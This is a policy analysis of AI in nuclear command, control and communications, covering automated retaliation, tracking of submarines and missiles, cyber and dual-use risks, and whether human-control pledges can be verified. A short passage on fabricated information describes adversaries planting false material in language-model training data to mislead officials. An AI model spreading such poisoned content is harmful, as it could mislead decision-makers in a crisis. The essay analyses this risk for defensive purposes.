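Automation lowers the yearly risk of nuclear war only if it cuts the chance of a deliberate attack by more than the chance that the system fires in error. Suppose that the chance of a deliberate attack is 1 in 1,000 a year without automation, and that an automated system would cut it by 10%, or 1 in 10,000 a year. To lower the overall risk, the system would have to start a war by mistake less than once in 10,000 years on average. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

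| Yearly chance of attack without automation | Cut in that chance | The machine's yearly chance of error must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1 in 20,000 |

The safer a country already is, the more reliable the machine has to be, and that reliability would be very hard to demonstrate. The four American threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 came at a rate of nearly three a year. If a machine faced three such false alarms a year, it would have to launch in response to fewer than 1 in 30,000 of them to keep the annual chance of a mistaken launch below 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident that it met this standard, engineers would need to test it on about 90,000 realistic false alarms without a single mistaken launch.

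A defender of automation could fairly reply that people also make mistakes, so the comparison should credit the machine with any mistaken human launches it prevents. If people launching on warning would start a war by mistake once in 20,000 years, and the machine replaced them completely, its permitted error rate in the first row would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,700. But a country could remove the same human error by giving up launch on warning, without adding the machine's errors.

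Leaders could also switch the system on only in a crisis. It would then have fewer chances to misfire, but it would not protect against a surprise attack in peacetime, and false alarms may be more common in a crisis.

If the rival feared that the machine might fire by mistake, it would have a new reason to strike first or to build its own machine, which would add to the total risk of a mistaken launch. Automation could then raise the chance of a deliberate attack, in which case no error rate would be low enough to pass the test.

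Automatic retaliation would probably benefit the United States little because its submarines already make retaliation likely. A state with few weapons that could survive an attack might gain more, but its automated system would make more mistakes if its warning sensors were also poor.

### Ways to lengthen decision time

Submarines that survive a first strike let a president wait. Blair writes that they can go months without orders from above. Their weakness is communication, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as a persistent problem in combat. Someone with the authority to give an order must also survive. Blair would therefore make protecting nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) the first priority of American nuclear modernization, even at the expense of new weapons, and would plan to move the president quickly to a survivable command post.

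O'Brien lists cheaper measures that require no automated decisions, such as mobile command posts, letters of last resort like those on British submarines, and equipment for refueling the next Air Force One in flight.

Lowther and McGiffin object that absorbing a first strike means accepting the deaths of many Americans. This is true, but automatic retaliation would not stop warheads already in flight. It would save those lives only if it deterred the attack, and submarines that would survive a first strike can deter an attack too. Schwartz and Horowitz also consider stronger second-strike forces the surest protection against automated threats.

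A country could also give up launch on warning. Blair would abolish both launch on warning and the silo-based missiles that encourage it. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) calls on nuclear-armed states to extend decision time and move away from launch on warning. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the option argue that a president is unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence.

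A president is already allowed to wait, but that may matter little if everyone around him expects him to launch. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said that American policy assumed the country could absorb the first wave of an attack, but "at the operational level it was never accepted." President Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning, yet Blair reported in 2018 that exercises still pressed the president for a quick decision.

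Brown and Lewis propose keeping the weapons but having the president order the military to plan and practice for retaliating days after an attack, and to be able to prepare new options during that time. Some forces would stay on alert to give the president time to confirm who had attacked and on what scale.

The United States could adopt such a policy without telling an enemy that it would always wait. Under a Reagan-era directive described by the National Security Archive (2019), the country was not to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner," but was to leave Soviet planners uncertain about its response. That uncertainty might preserve some of the deterrent value of prompt launch, although a rival that took the possibility of prompt launch seriously would still have to prepare for it.

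Waiting to retaliate would make good information after an attack more important. The Institute for Defense Analyses suggests deciding in advance what a president would need to know and how soon. The Federation of American Scientists warns that work on satellite sensors for detecting nuclear explosions has fallen behind other modernization. A country that planned to wait would need those sensors more than it needed faster launch software.

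Lower alert levels would go further by making a quick launch physically impossible. Brown and Lewis list methods including pinning open the safety switches in missile silos, covering the silos with several meters of soil, removing guidance parts and storing warheads away from missiles. These measures would delay a launch whether a frightened president ordered it or a faulty machine triggered it.

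The main objection to lowering alert levels is that in a crisis each side might race to make its missiles ready again, and one might attack before the other had finished. The Obama administration rejected this step in 2010 partly for that reason. The danger would be smaller if submarines at sea stayed ready, because a rival could not escape retaliation by destroying the silos first. But it would remain serious for a country that kept most of its weapons on land.

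*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) proposes the more limited step of keeping AI used for warning and launch systems physically disconnected from launch authority. This would not give a president more time to decide, but there would be no risk of a race to restore readiness, because the missiles could stay on alert.

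## Nuclear risks from AI outside the launch chain

A state could keep people in charge of every step from warning to launch and still use AI in ways that push a rival toward nuclear war. Critics therefore say the pledge covers too little. It leaves out early warning and advice to leaders, which are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and critics also worry about AI outside NC3, in conventional forces, cyber operations and propaganda.

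In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026) calls the statement on human control that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima "low-hanging fruit," because few leaders would want to give a computer the power to launch. Ford, who ran arms control policy at the State Department in 2020, sees more danger where conventional fighting meets nuclear deterrence than inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025), likewise warns that AI can affect escalation even when it is not part of nuclear systems. Pakistan made a similar point when it abstained on resolution 80/23.

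### Finding missiles and submarines

Russia and China rely heavily on truck-mounted missiles to retaliate after a first strike, while the United States, Britain and France rely on submarines. An enemy that could use AI to find all these weapons might hope to destroy them at once, and a state that feared this might launch first in a crisis. Both states could still keep a pledge of human control over nuclear launches, because people would make each decision.

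AI could help states find each other's mobile missile launchers and submarines, because they collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than analysts can examine. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment says on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a program could learn to recognize mobile launchers from images, including photographs of military parades. An approximate location could be enough, because an attacker could cover a small area with nuclear warheads. Narrowing the search would reduce the number needed. At sea, software could combine data from sonar, sensors that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar that might pick up a submarine's wake.

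China is working on a network of this kind, called Transparent Ocean. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) describes a system of seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, with an AI layer called the "Deep Blue Brain" that would merge their data. The project is still in research and prototyping, and Horowitz thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent.

Other sources take the threat to submarines more seriously. According to Su and colleagues, a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued that the United States should build mobile land-based missiles because AI and better sensors might expose its submarines. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) concludes that hiding missile submarines may become impossible by the 2050s, and Asia Times reports a forecast that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s.

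The physics makes the earlier date hard to believe. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, writes that American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometers to hide in, and that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they occasionally collide. Better software cannot fully make up for a fainter signal, because a program set to catch quieter sounds will also raise more false alarms. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is also shortening the range of underwater acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied.

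*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI as ways to detect submarines. Only AI that processes passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improved detection, and the gain was gradual. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because the same sensors are easier to use near home. Russia and China keep their missile submarines close to their own coasts, where they could use the sensors to detect American submarines hunting them.

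Mobile launchers are probably easier to find, but MacDonald (2021) is skeptical about tracking them from space. His models in *Hide and Seek* show that it would take at least 50 radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, though satellites may have become cheaper since then. Even so, cheap countermeasures could defeat the system. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared with Winter-Levy, mentions decoy vehicles and netting over roads.

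An attacker would also have to destroy almost every weapon at about the same time. The table shows the chance of destroying all of them if each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real attempts would not be independent, since one good decoy might save many launchers and one breakthrough might expose them all. But the table still shows why small arsenals are at greater risk. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure, while smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so even one that survived could be ruinous for the attacker.

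The strongest reply is that AI may invent new detection methods. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could change the balance by the mid-2030s. Given the pace of AI research, 20-year forecasts of safety deserve some caution. Still, a new method would probably need new sensors at sea or in orbit, and a rival would have time to respond while they were being built. An attacker also could not rehearse the whole strike, so a president would have to trust an untested claim that the software had found every target.

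A defender can become alarmed without that much certainty. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, affect the nuclear risks that states will take. A worried state might build more weapons, as FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warned, or adopt launch on warning. SIPRI thinks China is probably expanding its nuclear arsenal partly out of concern about advanced American conventional forces, which are likely to become more autonomous. AI tracking could therefore increase the danger years before it works, or even if it never works.

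### Attacks on dual-use systems

Some military equipment serves both conventional and nuclear forces. American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missiles, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire either. An enemy might attack such equipment to win a conventional battle, and the victim might mistake the attack for the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear weapons.

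Ford describes the leaders of two nuclear-armed states at war as playing two games at once, one to win the conventional fight and one to keep it from becoming nuclear. Software trained for the first game might recommend destroying a command bunker because the enemy's army depends on it. If the bunker also relays nuclear orders, the enemy's leaders might use their nuclear weapons before they lose control of them.

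Speed makes such a mistake harder to catch. Ford cites a report that an operator using the US military's Maven system can approve 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. At the faster rate, the operator has 45 seconds per target, which leaves little time to consider what else a building might be used for.

Such attacks have happened in recent wars. In May 2025, India struck Pakistan's Nur Khan air base, near the country's nuclear command centers, using BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. In 2024 and 2025, AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers.

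Neither case led to nuclear use, and how much AI added to the danger is unclear. Pakistan had reason to worry about a fast missile aimed at that base, regardless of how it was guided. AI probably mattered more in Ukraine, where it helped drones find their targets despite Russian defenses. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons.

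Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so a promise about launch decisions would not restrict its actions. Other non-nuclear states could create similar risks. Su and colleagues suggest that Japan, for example, might develop cyber and electronic weapons against a rival's nuclear command if it lost confidence in American protection.

Cyberattacks on nuclear command are an old idea. Ford writes that in the early 1980s the US Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a unit to explore jamming Soviet networks and feeding false signals into them. AI could make such operations easier, and Winter-Levy considers them the most plausible way for AI to threaten NC3. But he points out that an attacker would need lasting access to well-protected networks and could not test its malware on them. Some command systems barely use digital technology.

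These obstacles make it unlikely that a cyberattack could disarm a nuclear power, but a failed attack could still be dangerous. A state that found an intruder in its command network might not know whether the intruder was spying or preparing to disable it. Su and colleagues also mention that a third party might stage an attack to provoke a war. Both sides would probably use AI to detect intrusions, and Ford worries that a false report of an attack from such a system could make a government feel it had to launch quickly.

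Software could also make conventional war safer by checking every proposed target against a list of sites with nuclear roles. But the list would have gaps, because states keep many of those roles secret.

### Fabricated information in a crisis

Generative AI makes it easy to forge a video of a president or a recording of a general. A forgery might deceive a rival's leaders directly, or frighten the public into demanding action. Ford suggests that AI could tailor disinformation to a particular leader's emotional "hot buttons", and he thinks Western democracies are especially exposed. He discusses this only briefly, and there is less evidence for it than for attacks on dual-use systems.

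A fabricated news story has already provoked a nuclear threat without the use of AI. In December 2016, Pakistan's defense minister read a false report that Israel had threatened a nuclear attack, and he reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel said the report was fictitious, and nothing further happened. The two countries were not in a crisis, which probably made the mistake easier to correct.

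A fake video could change how people interpret an ambiguous alarm, though it cannot make a satellite detect a missile. Officials who already expect an attack have more reason to believe an alarm, so a forgery that convinced them war was close could lead them to trust a false one.

False information could also reach officials through their own software. Ford cites reports that Russia has planted false accounts of its war in Ukraine on Wikipedia and in the training data of Western language models. The mistaken American intelligence report about a Chinese ship in 2026 came from an analyst's use of a language model, and an adversary could deliberately cause a similar error by planting false material.

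Small groups and individuals can make forgeries too. The American promise to keep a human in the loop when "informing" the president offers little protection against them, because that human may believe the forgery. Leaders could check with each other by hotline if they still trusted the voice on the line.

### Whether the pledge should be wider

The best argument for a narrow pledge is that nuclear-armed states would probably reject a wider one. None of them voted for resolution 80/23, even though it covered only NC3. A limit on AI tracking would require some of them to give up a capability they want. Stefanick quotes an American commander who told Congress in 2018 that an armed Chinese missile submarine would be a capability that "must be countered." A limit on tracking could also do harm, because navies can use the same sensors to protect their own submarines.

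Violations of a narrow promise are also easier to recognize. A nuclear launch by a machine without a human decision would plainly violate the Lima sentence. If states instead promised not to use AI to threaten each other's deterrents, they could argue for years about whether a better sonar program broke that promise.

Supporters also see the pledge as a first step. Getto calls the Lima sentence "a promising starting point" for a broader accord, although he says the Trump administration rolled it back. That is at least partly wrong, since the administration restated the American pledge in the same month. Su and colleagues favor easily achievable near-term goals because such goals can keep governments interested in further talks.

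The commitment to human control over nuclear launch decisions has not yet led to further steps on these wider risks. SIPRI suggests hotlines and advance notifications, which would not require any state to give up weapons. The planned US–Chinese channel for AI incidents might also help if either government used it in a military emergency. States could also promise not to interfere with each other's nuclear command networks. This promise would be nearly as simple as the Lima sentence but harder to accept, because it would also protect the conventional forces that use the same networks.

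The pledge's narrow scope would do more harm if people thought the pledge solved the whole problem. A survey experiment could test this by telling half the participants about the pledge, then asking everyone how worried they are about submarine tracking, cyberattacks and forgeries. If those told about it were less worried, the pledge would be falsely reassuring them, since it covers none of these dangers. In governments, the evidence would be that officials cited the pledge as a reason to refuse other limits, or cut back other work on nuclear risk after making the pledge.

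The UN debate of October 2025 offers a little evidence on both sides. The United States, Britain and France restated their pledge and may have been offering it as a substitute for resolution 80/23, though they would probably have voted against the resolution anyway. But Mexico and its co-sponsors used the Lima sentence to ask for more.

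## Whether the promise can be verified

Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a launch needs a person's approval. A government could therefore break its promise of human control without anyone outside noticing, perhaps until it launched its missiles. Some analysts conclude that no country should rely on another's promise. Others think the promise can still affect how a government designs and pays for its own systems.

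### Why counting does not work

Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800 strategic launchers. China has about 550, including empty silos, and Britain and France together have about 96. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, proposes a freeze at these numbers, which states could check fairly easily with their own satellites and other intelligence. Launchers are large and slow to build, so rivals would probably notice extra ones in time to respond.

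An automatic launch system might need only new software and a connection between two computers. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that inspectors would be of little help, because nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing its code, and a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. It concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable."

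The crews at missile bases are a physical part of human control, but seeing a crew at its post does not show that a launch depends on that crew. In *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, Blair (1997) told Congress that the Russian General Staff could launch either by sending codes to the commanders of individual weapons, who would carry out the order, or by firing land-based missiles itself from war rooms near Moscow, bypassing every crew.

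Software can also change quickly, so an inspector who had read every line of code on Monday would not know what was running on Tuesday. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which is about limits on training advanced AI, some chips might be able to produce cryptographic evidence of how they were used without disclosing the details. In a nuclear command system, that evidence would cover only the computers that a government had declared.

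Inspection would be dangerous even if it worked. To prove that a person must approve a launch, a state would have to show how its orders travel and who handles them. An enemy could use that information to decide which bunkers and radio links to destroy first.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough monitoring to expose cheating, but not so much that the monitored state becomes easier to attack. They find that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it thought the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, rather than because it had weapons to hide. Most Cold War agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor by itself. Daley adds that better analysis can make the problem worse, because a state that admits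 inspectors must consider what a rival's future software might infer from the data the inspectors collect.

Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model also suggests why a promise that nobody can check might still hold. In simplified form, a state keeps an agreement if

*pL* ≥ *G*,

where *p* is the chance that others discover a violation, *L* is what the state would then lose, and *G* is what it gains by cheating in secret. For automated launch, *p* is small, so the promise is stable only if *G* is small too. It may well be, because an automatic retaliation system deters a rival only if the rival knows about it. A secret system could still reassure the state's own leaders, as supporters of Perimeter say it did.

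Unlike AI in the launch decision, AI in early warning or targeting is useful whether or not a rival knows about it. A promise limited to the launch decision is therefore more likely to hold than one covering all of NC3, though outsiders cannot properly check either.

### What outsiders could observe

Governments could still offer each other some evidence. The table lists the main kinds and what each would leave open.

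| Evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | The rule a government has set for itself | Whether its systems follow the rule |
| Descriptions of procedure | Who has to act, and in what order | Whether there is another way to launch |
| Exercises | That people take part, and how much time they have | Whether the system needs them |
| Exchanges between officers | How the other side understands its own rules | What the officers do not know or will not discuss |
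| Demonstrations on sample systems | That a particular safeguard works | Whether the real system contains it |
| Disclosure after incidents | What people and machines did under pressure | Incidents that the government kept secret |

Doctrine is the easiest evidence for states to provide, and resolution 80/23 calls on them to publish it. Descriptions of procedure are more useful because they contain more details that later evidence could contradict. For example, according to Su and colleagues, India has said publicly that a cabinet committee reviews its command arrangements and the procedures for each stage of alert. If a former official later described a launch procedure that skipped those stages, outsiders could compare that account with India's public statement.

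A rival can learn a good deal about how a state would launch its missiles by watching its exercises. Blair testified that Russian procedures allowed 15 minutes for the whole response to an attack, including three or four for the top leaders to decide, and that observers had seen Russia practice this many times. A drill in which missiles received their orders faster than anyone could have approved them would be a warning sign of automation. But a state could have people approve the launch in every exercise and still switch to an automatic mode in war.

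Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from conversations with retired officers, who disagreed about whether anyone had to push a button. Serving officers would be more guarded, but they could still explain what their side means by "human control," which would at least prevent some misunderstandings.

As a demonstration, two governments could build a model command system and test whether it ever transmitted a launch order without a person's approval. Neither would have to reveal its real code. Daley cites an encouraging precedent in the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test ban treaty. The comparison is limited, because an underground explosion shakes the ground whether or not the government cooperates, while testing a model command system proves nothing about the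 system a government actually uses.

Only disclosure after an incident shows how the real system behaved when people thought an attack might be under way. The US Senate report on the 1979 and 1980 false alerts described how crews recognized bad data, and it also exposed weaknesses in the warning system. The planned US–Chinese channel for AI incidents could carry shorter reports of this kind if either government were willing to send them.

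All this evidence is better for showing that a state has broken its promise than for confirming that it has kept it. A retired general can reveal that an automatic mode exists, as Khalin did for Perimeter, but no number of exercises can show that a state has no such mode.

### The 1994 detargeting agreement

The United States and Russia have made a nuclear promise that neither could verify. In January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced in Moscow that their strategic missiles would no longer have targets by May 30. Their statement, in GovInfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), says that the two countries would no longer conduct day-to-day nuclear operations "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries."

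The American side of the agreement is fairly well documented. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), three of the four US missile types held no targeting information after the change. The fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant target setting, so the Air Force aimed it at the open ocean.

Less is known about Russia because, as Blair told Congress, the agreement had no provision for verification. His own research indicated that Russia had put its missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in their memories. The General Staff could restore those targets to all its silo-based missiles over a computer network in ten seconds. *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative* (Waller, 1997) quotes the head of Russia's missile forces telling American television that he could retarget and launch most of his weapons within minutes.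 A Russian admiral said retargeting submarine missiles could take an hour.

American missiles could return to their old targets about as fast, so the agreement gave neither president meaningfully more time. It did offer some protection against accidents, because an American missile launched by mistake would land in the ocean. The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting' Pledge* reports that supporters of the agreement expected accidental launches from either side to miss, but that Blair disagreed about Russian missiles, which he believed would switch back to their main wartime targets as they took off. Nobody could settle the question without inspections.

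The agreement also had symbolic value, and other governments copied it. Britain and Russia made a similar arrangement in February 1994. The United States and China followed in June 1998, although ten days later a Pentagon briefer's understanding was that nobody had worked out the details, according to FAS's *Mutual Detargeting News*. Blair's 1997 testimony found that launch on warning was still Russia's main option, which suggests that the US–Russian agreement did not have the far-reaching effects on strategic planning that the Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* had predicted in 1994.

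Politicians then claimed far more for the agreement than it had achieved. Waller counted 147 occasions by the end of 1996 on which Clinton or his senior officials said that no Russian missiles were aimed at the United States. On at least 33 of them, the president or vice president said that no nuclear missiles from any country were aimed there, although China had refused an offer to detarget. Waller criticized the administration and wanted a national missile defense, but the quotations support his complaint. Clinton told Congress on January 24, 1995, that not one Russian missile was pointed at American children, a day before the false alarm over the Norwegian research rocket reached Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

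The pledge of human control could be harder to reverse than detargeting where the equipment requires a person. American missile crews have to turn keys, and replacing the crews would take new hardware and probably years. But if Perimeter has both an automated and an automatic mode, as Khalin says, a Russian leader might be able to reverse the pledge as quickly as the General Staff could restore missile targets.

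### Proposals for going further

*Common definitions.* Su and colleagues want nuclear-armed states to identify which features of AI systems they find destabilizing and where in a command system those features would matter. They suggest that a UN study could collect governments' views. Two states could begin by themselves, but the definitions would work as a general standard only if all nine accepted them. Definitions would let outsiders judge whether a government's description of its system matched its promise, but not whether the description was true. Russia would be hard to persuade, because it rejects most of the terms now in use.

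The five NPT nuclear-weapon states have all made some version of the pledge, but they have made no formal joint declaration. Su and colleagues say that the five have broadly accepted the principle as "an implicit norm" and that explicit confirmation is still important. A joint declaration would need only five governments to agree, and a text as narrow as the Lima sentence would require little from any of them. The main gain would be Russia's acceptance of the same wording as the other four. The declaration would not cover India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, and it would be no easier to verify than the separate promises.

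Su and colleagues also suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They report that no such system is thought to be in operation, which makes a ban easier to accept, but Russia might see the ban as an attempt to stop Poseidon.

The Arms Control Association is working with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and a European partner on "firebreaks," specific safeguards against the worst effects of AI in nuclear operations. According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, the partners will first assess these safeguards for the United States, partly through tabletop exercises, and then ask experts whether they would suit other nuclear-armed states.

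Kimball gives several examples. Automatic "tripwires" in a command system would block any step toward nuclear use that a person had not approved. Warning software would have no physical connection to launch authority. Militaries would not use AI-assisted software to choose targets for nuclear war plans or to pick new ones during a nuclear war.

Each government could adopt such measures alone, so firebreaks don't depend on a treaty. They would also make the pledge more durable, since reconnecting two systems takes more work than changing a setting. It is somewhat easier to show an inspector that a cable is missing than to show what a program is for, though a state could hide a second cable. The rule on targeting would meet the most resistance. Kimball quotes Admiral Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to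 the command's mission.

Kimball also proposes that nuclear-armed states regularly report the AI tools they use in nuclear command to a standing group of government experts. The Arms Control Association proposes independent audits as well. Auditors with security clearances from their own government could read the real code without exposing it to an enemy, but other countries would have to trust their findings.

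The Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), an expert group that the Netherlands launched at the 2023 summit, proposed a legally binding instrument in September 2025. According to UNODA's *Responsible by Design* (2025), a UN account of a discussion with the commission's members, the instrument would keep humans in control of any decision to authorize a nuclear strike. It would have its full effect only if every nuclear-armed state joined. Britain is the only nuclear-armed state among the governments that GC REAIM's own report, also titled *Responsible by Design* (2025), lists as having commented on the draft.

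The agreement would turn a policy into a legal duty, so a later government could not drop it by issuing new guidance. It would add no protection for the warning or the execution of the order. The commission also wanted a permanent forum on military AI where states could have questioned each other about their systems, but RSIS notes that the A Coruña summit left that proposal out too.

In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts meeting near Rome adopted the Rome Declaration. More than 200 people took part in the conference, including AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026). The full text, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that humans keep meaningful control.

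This treaty would cover much more than the leader's decision, and the nuclear-armed states would again have to agree. "Reckless" is a poor word for a prohibition, because no government considers its own program reckless. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who calls the declaration a useful starting point whose value depends on governments turning it into rules. The declaration also asks nuclear-armed states for "fail-safe reviews," which look for ways that a person or an AI could take control of or manipulate their weapons. Each state could do such a review by itself, and the United States already has.

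Neither treaty is likely soon, since no nuclear-armed state voted even for resolution 80/23. But a treaty might still be possible even if it is hard to verify. Governments concluded the Biological Weapons Convention, which Daley points out still has no standing international system to verify it.

### What an unverifiable promise is worth

Doubts about the pledge are well founded when a state is deciding whether to trust a rival. An article in War on the Rocks observes that even if every nuclear-armed state made the pledge, there would be "no simple way to verify these commitments." *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* advises states not to rely on mutual agreements to limit AI in their nuclear systems. Even if an American president believed Russia's promise was sincere, it would be unwise to spend less on preventing a false alarm in Moscow.

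The same article nevertheless recommends that each country restrict risky uses of AI in its own nuclear forces, whatever its rivals do. By its criteria, an application is safer when, for example, people have time to review the output and when the rest of the system can work without the AI. A public pledge can support such restraint. Detargeting is modest evidence of this, because the United States changed its missiles' settings even though Russia had no way to check.

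Domestic law can make the promise firmer still. Congress has written the principle of positive human action into a policy statement, which gives its committees a standard to apply when the Pentagon asks for money to modernize NC3. The committees can also see classified plans that foreign inspectors would not. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence had to give the House of Lords an answer in 2025, though the answer revealed very little. Su and colleagues report that the ministry said research on the risks of AI in "sensitive applications" was under way.

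Keeping the promise also costs money, because a government has to train crews, staff command posts and maintain the links between them. Outsiders can see some of this spending. If a country closed its launch crew schools while modernizing its missiles, other governments would have reason to question whether it was keeping the promise.

These domestic effects depend on legislators, auditors and journalists who can challenge the military. Waller found no institutional checks and balances on Russia's strategic forces in the 1990s. The pledge may therefore restrain the United States and Britain more than Russia, China or North Korea, which has not made the pledge. No government has pointed to an NC3 program that it redesigned or canceled because of the pledge, so the argument that it has influence is based more on how defense bureaucracies usually work than on a known example.

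The pledge still has some value. It gives officials a reason to refuse an automatic launch system, and a state that built such a system in secret would gain little deterrence from it. But the pledge is much weaker as evidence of what a rival has built, and governments that present it as proof of safety would repeat Clinton's mistake.
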